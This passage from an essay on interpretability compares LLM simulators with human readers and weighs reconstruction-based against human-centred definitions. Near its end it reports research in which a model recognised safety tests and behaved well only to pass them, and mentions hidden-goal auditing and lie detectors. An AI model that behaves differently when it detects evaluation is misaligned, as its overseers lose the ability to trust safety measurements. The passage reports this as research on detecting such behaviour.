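Explanations raised the scores only slightly, whether they were lists of concepts, highlighted words or written reasons. This held for three of the four simulators, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse. The quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. One method represented "dentist" by the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", and another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class. A person would learn much more from the first list, but the simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method.

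These explanations may have given the simulators no new information. Poché and colleagues think it more likely that the simulators classified the texts themselves instead of imitating the classifier, although they say their results don't prove this. Explanations helped most on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which was hard for the simulators. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier usually lowered its score.

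One remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation method that only names the predicted class, such as by giving the concept "surgeon" next to a decision for "Class_0". The simulator can learn from this what the label stands for, but nothing about how the classifier works. The method still outperformed every real concept-based method they tested. Censoring the class names in explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a telling detail can also reveal what the label stands for.

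They make five recommendations for such tests:

- Include more cases in which the classifier errs, since these show what is specific to it.
- Include a method that merely leaks the labels, as a baseline that any real method should beat.
- Use several simulators, report the results for each, and prefer better language models.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of effects as well as their statistical significance.
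- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

Two of these may conflict, because fewer tasks will be difficult for a better language model. The simulators in the study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step before answering. Larger ones might attend more closely to the explanation, but their greater knowledge would also make it easier to answer without it.

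An explanation can also help a simulator by containing information about the task rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how small language models would answer questions about a passage. After reading Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning for one question, GPT-5-mini exactly predicted Llama's answer to another question 24 percentage points more often. The same reasoning also raised its accuracy in predicting two other models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, and less of it from information about Llama. Without the comparison to other models, the whole gain would have appeared to come from information about Llama.

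### People and language models on the same test

Singh and colleagues did not test people, and they concede that "it is unclear how well this measures the human-interpretability of representations". Finding out would require giving people and simulators the same explanations.

Researchers tried replacing human readers with algorithms before language models were good enough for the role. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to make predictions from explanations, then compared their accuracy with that of people, including the students in Hase and Bansal's study. To be useful for choosing between methods, an algorithm only had to do well with explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't, even if its accuracy differed from theirs.

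*Do Models Explain Themselves?* provides the best evidence for using language models in place of human readers. After the researchers corrected for chance, GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as often as the readers agreed with each other, while GPT-3 agreed much less often. On one dataset, where GPT-4 agreed with people even more than they agreed with each other, the researchers used GPT-4 in place of people. They kept human readers for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions.

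Hong and Roth report that on questions from StrategyQA, a language model made the same prediction as their volunteers only about 60% of the time, whether or not they saw explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The difference between the tasks may explain why the two studies conflict. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, readers judged whether an explanation implied an answer, which mostly tests reading. Hong and Roth's readers had to predict GPT-4's answer even when the explanation didn't settle it, and people and language models may guess in different ways.

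The benefit of explanations differed even more. They raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15, but the volunteers' by only 0.02. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the language models judged more explanations than the volunteers and could decline to answer. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model scored 0.405 on one type of yes/no question, which is worse than guessing, so part of its gain may have come from answering more often. Still, a researcher with only the language models' results would have concluded that the explanations were very useful to people.

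Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared a language model with human readers on images. They studied *sparse autoencoders*, networks that turn another network's activation into a long list of features, most of them ideally zero, and rebuild the activation from that list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the neuron-scoring method by having one model write captions for 16 squares of each image. The language model Gemma then used the captions to name the concept behind a feature and predict the feature's activation on other images. Sixteen people did a similar task with the images themselves, for two features that most of them recognised as branches and water.

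Across 14 images, Gemma's scores and the people's correlated at 0.62. With so few images, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero. Gemma also scored higher than the average person on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 on branches and 0.88 against 0.63 on water. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that their score captures the quality of explanations as people perceive it, but two features that are easy to name are too little evidence for that. The people also worked from descriptions they had written themselves, so the study doesn't show whether they could have used Gemma's.

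In the study's other main result, autoencoders recovered between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, but the average score for describing their features never exceeded 0.43. One autoencoder recovered 95% of the variance, but its features scored only 0.02. A network can therefore rebuild activations almost perfectly from features that Gemma couldn't describe well. These rebuilds start from a long list of numbers, so they don't test whether a short text would be enough. The study tested people on only two features, so it doesn't show whether they could have named the others. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which leave out much of what is in an image.

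*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several ways researchers validate language models as stand-ins for participants, including asking people whether they can tell a model's text from a person's. A language model could pass that test and still understand explanations that would baffle the people it imitates.

### Are agents the readers who matter?

If agents are the intended readers, it doesn't matter that they don't resemble people. Singh and colleagues make a reasonable practical case for treating agents as the intended readers. When an agent chooses a statistical model, reads it and writes up the conclusions, everyone who relies on those conclusions benefits if the agent reads the model correctly. On a dataset about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed coefficients led agents to report a small effect of gender that they had tended to miss with standard tools.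 This raised one agent's grade from 4.6 to 8.6. A regulator would want to know about such an effect and might not care whether a person or an agent had read the coefficients.

The opposing view is that a test with agents doesn't measure what people wanted from interpretable models, which was to be able to decide when to follow a model, challenge its decisions and notice faults like the one in the pneumonia model. A doctor who receives an agent's summary still has to decide whether to believe it, so she has to judge the agent instead of the model. The hidden predictors make this harder, because an agent that takes HingeEBM's text at face value may tell her in clear English that the slope is 1.54, and she will have no reason to suspect that this is wrong for half of the cases.

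The objection doesn't apply to the score as Singh and colleagues define it. They call it "agent interpretability", and the claim that GPT-4o can answer questions about a model from its text is precise and useful. But citing that score as evidence that people understand the model, or dropping tests with people because agents do well, would confuse agents' performance with human understanding.

It is also unclear how much agents need such texts. An agent that can run a model can get an exact prediction from it without working through a printed equation. The text is probably most useful to an agent as a guide to what to look for, as in the mortgage example. A misleading text does less harm if the agent checks it against the model's predictions.

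The score also depends on which language model is the reader. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with those of GPT-5.4 and at 0.85 with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the three broadly agreed on which models were easy to read. But GPT-5.4's scores were usually lower than GPT-4o's, and Haiku's were higher. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of complex model, the score was 0.53 with GPT-4o as the reader and 0.15 with GPT-5.4, although both read the same text.

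## What each definition leaves out, and attempts to combine them

Reconstructability would be a much better measurement if a text's score didn't depend on which language model read it. It would still be a poor definition of interpretability, because someone can rebuild a model without gaining anything that people want from an interpretable one.

### Why a successful rebuild isn't enough

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

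1. People want interpretable models so that they can understand them, trust them for good reasons and find their faults.
2. A definition of interpretability fails if a model can satisfy it completely without making any of this possible.
3. A machine can rebuild some models from descriptions that make none of this possible.
4. So reconstructability can't define interpretability.

Such descriptions exist. For example, a text of 103 unrelated words can store a random rule, and a natural language autoencoder that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one.

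An engineer who has to move a model to different hardware may care only about getting an exact copy, not about understanding the model. Engineers already have words for this, such as porting and compression, and don't need to call it interpretability.

Someone defending the reconstruction definition could treat reconstructability as a precise property that often turns out to be useful. That is reasonable if the property is not also called interpretability. But if interpretability is defined as reconstructability, no experiment can show that a model is easy to rebuild and hard to interpret. The same problem arises when interpretability is defined as the depth of a decision tree.

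The defender can also rightly say that "interpretable" means people can interpret a model, not that anyone has, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in tea. So a reader who misses a fault doesn't prove that the model was uninterpretable. This reply fails against the 103-word code, because nobody could learn the model's faults by reading the code. But that example is invented, and the best real case is less clear-cut.

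### A flaw in the data that readers found

Mehta and colleagues came across this case while modelling how the brain responds to spoken stories. A coding agent wrote a program that turned each word of a story, together with the ten words before it, into a list of features. As with the program for pictures, the score was the correlation between predicted and measured brain responses. It was calculated for one listener and three stories that the evaluator hadn't used for fitting. The scans measured responses at 95,556 points every two seconds.

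Over 238 versions, the score rose slowly from 0.031 to 0.067. The next version scored 0.104, well above the 0.079 for features taken from the language model GPT-2 XL. Mehta and colleagues read the program to find out why. The new features recorded only how far into the story each word came, and nothing about what the words meant. They scored about 0.090 on their own.

The researchers then averaged the response over all points in the brain at each moment of a scan. In all three people in the dataset, this average started unusually high and ended unusually low, whatever the story was. The new features were predicting the timing of the scan and had nothing to do with language.

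| Source of the features | The three stories used in the search | Ten new stories | New stories without the first and last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version before the jump | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| First version after the jump | 0.104 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

Researchers usually test on new data to catch spurious gains, but that didn't work here because the new scans had the same pattern at their edges. (All scores are lower on the new stories because the listener heard each one only once, so the measurements are noisier.) The gain disappeared only when Mehta and colleagues removed the edges, and the version after the jump then scored worse than the one before it. They now recommend cutting roughly 80 seconds from each end of every scan.

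They also ran their rebuild test on the flawed version, and both rebuilds recreated the features for position in the story. The result would have been the same if nobody had looked into the jump. A rebuilder that recognised the flaw and left those features out would have done worse on the test, because its predictions would have matched the original's less closely.

A defender can rightly reply that such a test should work this way, because a description that silently dropped a model's faults would be dangerous, and this one preserved the fault for a careful reader to find. People interpreted this model very well, so the case isn't an example of a rebuildable model that people couldn't interpret. It shows that the score is the same whether readers find the fault or just copy it, although finding it was the main benefit of having a readable program.

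The case is limited evidence that readable models help people find faults. The researchers knew where to look because of the sudden jump. They also had reason to suspect the scanner, because earlier work on the dataset had reported that responses in some parts of the brain drift during the first minute. The new version's name ended in "StoryArc", so a less careful reader could have thought it followed the plot. Nobody tested whether a person could have found the flaw from the 200-word description alone.

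### What a rebuild score doesn't record

The rebuild score also omits how much effort a person needs to understand a model. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends trying to understand neural networks completely, reports that his team can now isolate small circuits, sets of connected units that produce one behaviour, in networks trained to have few connections. Many of these circuits are "simple enough to fully understand with a day's work". A machine's rebuild score would be the same whether the reader was a researcher, for whom a day is very little, or a doctor with a patient waiting, for whom it is far too long.

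The score also doesn't show whether a description contains what its reader needs to know. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels mattered. Knowing that layers 7 and 9 interact doesn't much help a developer looking for a bug. Some details matter only for copying. When Mehta and colleagues read their program for predicting electrode recordings, they found redundant features and switches that never turned on. Removing these reduced the number of features from 3,852 to 3,392 and the score only from 0.0808 to 0.0805. Yet the rebuilds had looked closer to the original partly because they had nearly as many features, including useless ones.

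A good match with the original is also no reason to trust either model, since a perfect copy is wrong whenever the original is. It doesn't help anyone contest a decision either. Orgad and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention. An applicant who wants to challenge a refused loan needs a reason that applies to her case, and perhaps to know what she would have to change to get the loan. An engineer might be able to rebuild the bank's model exactly from a text the applicant has never seen. Even an explanation she understands won't help her much unless someone at the bank has to respond to her challenge.

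### Why rebuilding isn't necessary

These gaps show that a model can be reconstructable without being interpretable in the human-centred sense. The reverse also happens, because an explanation that covers very little of a model can still help people find an important fault in the model. The doctors who noticed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model needed only one of its graphs, which is not enough to rebuild the whole model.

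Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a more recent example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested how often it behaved badly and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the model behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases.

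One direction was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, though it is far from enough to rebuild Sonnet 4.5, or even the way it recognises tests. However, interfering with a model's activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind's researchers say a core difficulty is verifying that these don't cause the change in behaviour. Some of the 8% could therefore be due to side effects of the intervention.

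The doctors needed to know only that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and they could have been wrong about the amount. Requiring people to rebuild just the relevant part of the model, such as the asthma term, would therefore still require more than the doctors needed. A defender of reconstructability could loosen the tolerance until a rebuild with the right direction counts as a success, but the choice of tolerance would then depend on what the doctors are trying to find out, which the definition was supposed to leave out.

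### The case against putting people in the definition

The argument against defining interpretability as human understanding is that whether a model has some property shouldn't depend on who is reading, what they already know or how easily they are satisfied. Human understanding seems to depend on all three.

False explanations can satisfy people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the people with the least accurate heat maps agreed that they understood the AI. This is an objection to using ratings to measure understanding. Prediction tests identify most of the people who only feel that they understand, though some people in the same experiment predicted well while believing a false rule. To show that an explanation is false, researchers have to compare it with what the model computes, and rebuild tests can help with that.

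People also disagree about what counts as an explanation. *Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of how much each input contributed to a decision, but disagree about whether it explains anything. Neither is mistaken, because they have different questions. The paper proposes a record that answers several legitimate questions about one decision and shows where the answers diverge, rather than a single best explanation or a separate one for each audience.

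Interpretability can depend on the reader and still be a coherent idea, just as legibility is coherent even though a Greek text is legible only to people who read Greek. But this dependence makes general comparisons between models risky. One model may be more interpretable than another for engineers but not for doctors, and researchers would have to test both groups to find out.

The hardest problem for the human-centred definition is that a capable model may use concepts that nobody has. The definition would count such a model as uninterpretable, even though its workings could be quite simple in terms of those concepts. In response, Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, proposes using the model's internal representations to teach people new concepts, for example through "pre-explanation learning", before they try to understand an explanation that relies on them.

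There is some evidence that this can work. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Schut and colleagues found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, an AI system that plays chess better than any person. Grandmasters could learn these concepts. But grandmasters have spent most of their lives learning to see patterns on a chessboard, and most fields where AI models make decisions have few people with comparable expertise.

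Teaching can't remove the limits of human memory either. In a comment on Gao's essay, one reader argues that AI models absorb much of the world's extreme detail and that no human can hold all of it. Taking one question at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong.

Allowing for teaching also makes the human-centred definition less informative, because with unlimited lessons a patient person could learn to follow many models that nobody would call interpretable today. A claim that people can understand a model after being taught should therefore include how much teaching they had, just as a rebuild test needs a stated description budget.

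### Predicting a model in one's own terms

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* combines parts of both definitions. It counts a model as interpretable for a user if she can reach the model's results by her own reasoning, after translating between the model's variables and her own words. The paper calls this *inference equivariance* and draws it as a diagram:

$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
X^{(m)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;m\;\;} & Y^{(m)} \\
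{\scriptstyle \tau}\,\big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow\,{\scriptstyle \tau} \\
X^{(h)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;h\;\;} & Y^{(h)}
\end{array}
$$

The model $m$ turns inputs into outputs along the top. The user's reasoning $h$ does the same along the bottom, and the translation $\tau$ leads from the model's terms to hers. The model is interpretable for her if both routes from the top left to the bottom right always give the same result:

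$$
\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x
$$

The paper's example uses the digits 0 and 1, printed in black or red. The model receives two numbers. The user translates the first as "it is a one", the second as "it is red", and an output of 1 as "even". The model receives a black zero as $(0, 0)$ and outputs 1, which translates as "even". On the other route, the user is told that the digit is neither a one nor red, works out that it must be a zero, and concludes that it is even. The two routes agree, as they do for a red zero and a black one.

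The paper's table covers only those three digits. Suppose the model also outputs 1 for a red one. The user would say "odd", so the routes disagree on one of the four possible inputs, and the three she checked did not reveal this. The paper would call this model partially interpretable, because it treats interpretability as a matter of degree. Checking every input becomes impossible even for small pictures. There are $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible pictures with 100 black or white pixels, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

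The user's reasoning $h$ is in effect a rebuilt model, so this definition, like reconstructability, requires a match with the original's behaviour. But a person has to do the rebuilding in her own words, and the definition neither requires a written description nor limits its length. The paper accepts that any function is therefore interpretable in principle, because some combination of $h$ and $\tau$ will always make the two routes agree. For example, a random rule on ten bits is interpretable to a user who has memorised all 1,024 answers. The paper adds that a function that is interpretable in this sense may still be hard for many users to understand.

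Vague translations cause a similar problem. If $\tau$ turns every output into "a number", a user who always answers "a number" is never wrong. The paper excludes this case by requiring a sound translation, in which the new word applies to exactly the same objects as the old one, but that rule doesn't exclude the user with the perfect memory. So we learn little about a model from the definition until someone specifies which user it is for and how she can reason.

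### Adding conditions on the user's concepts and reasoning

In a later paper, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, conclude that being able to predict a model's outputs is essential but not enough. They require four properties, which they call symmetries because each one stays the same under certain changes:

- *Inference equivariance*: the user can predict the model's outputs in her own terms.
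- *Information invariance*: a much smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that matters for the output. If three yes/no facts about a picture settle the answer, there are only eight cases to check.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's concepts cover the same objects as the user's. Translating "black" as the French "noir" passes, and translating it as "un" fails.
- *Structural invariance*: the model belongs to a family of functions that the user can reason about.

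Their example for the last condition is a model that tends to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student can reason only about weighted sums, $s(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where a higher $s$ makes an output of 1 more likely. To predict this model, she needs a low $s$ for the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and a high one for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. But for any weights,

$$
s(0,0) + s(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = s(1,0) + s(0,1)
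$$

so she can't have both. A researcher who can also reason about a function with one bend in it has no trouble. For example, $x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher and not for the student.

This makes "given people" in the human-centred definition more precise than any of the informal versions do. Barbiero and colleagues use it to answer Murphy, who wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They argue that a definition can be universal and still take the user into account.

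Their theory takes as given the family of functions that a user can reason about. To find out which functions a doctor can reason about, someone has to run experiments with doctors, so researchers can use the mathematics to organise studies with people but not to replace them. The theory's conditions are also strict enough to rule out explanation methods that score each input, including LIME, which gave one of the few clear improvements in Hase and Bansal's study.

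A larger gap is that none of the four conditions requires the model to be right about the world. Three compare the model with the user's concepts and reasoning, and the fourth, information invariance, concerns only which parts of the input matter for the output. The pneumonia model could satisfy all four for a doctor who reads the asthma graph correctly but doesn't realise that the pattern it shows is a mistake. The flawed brain model could also have satisfied them before anyone found the flaw, because "position in the story" is an easy concept to understand. The conditions describe understanding in the same sense as the prediction tests, and leave out debugging for the same reason.

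*The Standard Interpretable Model* develops the approach into a procedure for building such theories. It derives mathematical conditions from premises about what a particular reader needs. For a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, the three premises are that the model and the reader agree on what each concept means, that the output depends only on those concepts, and that the model combines them in ways the reader can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the third premise, even if each condition is clear.

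Different premises give a different theory, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry. The paper explicitly allows the reader to be an expert, a group of people or another AI. Someone whose intended readers are doctors and someone whose intended readers are coding agents could use the same procedure and get different definitions, each internally consistent. They could use it to state their disagreement exactly, but not to settle whose readers matter.

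### Faithful, understandable and well communicated

Ayonrinde combines the definitions more simply, by requiring a good explanation to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person who receives it and effectively communicated. Requiring all three rules out the clearest counterexamples to both definitions, such as the 103-word code, which is faithful but impossible to understand, and a soothing story about why a bank refused a loan that is easy to understand but false.

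Communication can fail even when an explanation is true and uses only familiar ideas. In the maze experiments, everyone knew what "left" and "up" meant, but the written directions didn't help them reject wrong answers the way the highlighted path did.

Ayonrinde thinks that researchers who study the inner workings of networks have concentrated on faithfulness and neglected the other properties. Orgad and colleagues agree that the properties are independent, since an explanation can reflect a model accurately and still be unusable. This suggests testing faithfulness on the model itself, and testing understanding and communication in studies with people.

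But the three conditions conflict in practice. HingeEBM's printed equation was easier to read because it left out part of the model, which also made it less faithful. A list of requirements can't settle how much accuracy to give up for a text that people can follow, because that depends on the use. A rough summary that is good enough for choosing between two models could be dangerous when treating a patient.

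*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) makes a related proposal, that developers train an AI system by rewarding its explanations according to how well people do after reading them. In effect, a person would replace the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder. However, the proposal allows a language model to approximate the person, and a training run would need one because people are too slow. The system would then learn to write explanations that help the language model. Hong and Roth's language models gained far more from explanations than their volunteers did, so the reward could rise a lot while people learned very little.

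### Judging tools by what people can do with them

Some researchers think this search for a definition is a distraction. In *EIS II*, Casper (2023) describes drafting a definition of an interpretability tool and then losing interest in it. Casper argues that for an engineer, interpretability is a means to an end, and its tools compete with every other way of studying or fixing a model, including measuring its accuracy or looking at its training data.

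Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when Google's image software often labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice analyses the network in depth and publishes a detailed theory of the units involved. Another researcher edits the model as her theory suggests, and it begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees that it contains very few Black people and suggests adding more. Retraining mostly fixes the problem.

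The story shows that researchers who compare interpretability tools only with one another would miss methods like Bob's. It is invented, so it can't show how often simple methods win. Casper quotes a similar argument by Krishnan from 2020 that people who insist on interpretability treat one possible solution as if it were the problem.

Orgad and colleagues keep the word "interpretability" but also want to judge the research by its results. They call it actionable if it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They ask how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested whether it helps. The brain-scan finding does well by this standard because it led to a specific instruction about how much of each scan to remove, and the scores with and without the edges show the reason for that instruction.

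They also want researchers to compare their tools with ordinary alternatives. In one benchmark they cite, prompting or retraining a language model often changed its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. For explanations meant to help users, they call for studies of whether people make better decisions with them, which again means testing explanations on people.

Google DeepMind's researchers came to a similar view after working on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, which in hindsight they consider a significant mistake. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would allow people to do. The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders'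 features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They did find the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Their experience is some of the most direct evidence against relying on rebuild scores, although these scores measured rebuilding from lists of numbers rather than from text.

Practical tests can mislead too, as the same researchers admit. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it is about to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every lie the model doesn't announce. The brain-scan case is a stronger example. The program was meant to predict brain responses, and adding the flawed features improved its predictions more than any other step in the search, so anyone judging the features only by their usefulness for prediction would have kept them.

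Gao objects that a person can sometimes fix broken software by changing settings at random, but won't know when the fix will stop working. Someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing that a new kind of model will break it. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, adds that in research generally, nobody can yet tell which discoveries will turn out to be useful, so demanding a use at the start could eliminate some of the best work. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every project to be useful immediately.

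These objections weaken the case for judging each piece of research by its immediate use, but they don't show that a single definition is needed after all. Google DeepMind's researchers say that semantics are unimportant here, yet one of the practical tests they recommend closely resembles the debugging part of the human-centred definition. In this test, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another team has to find the goal without being told what it is.
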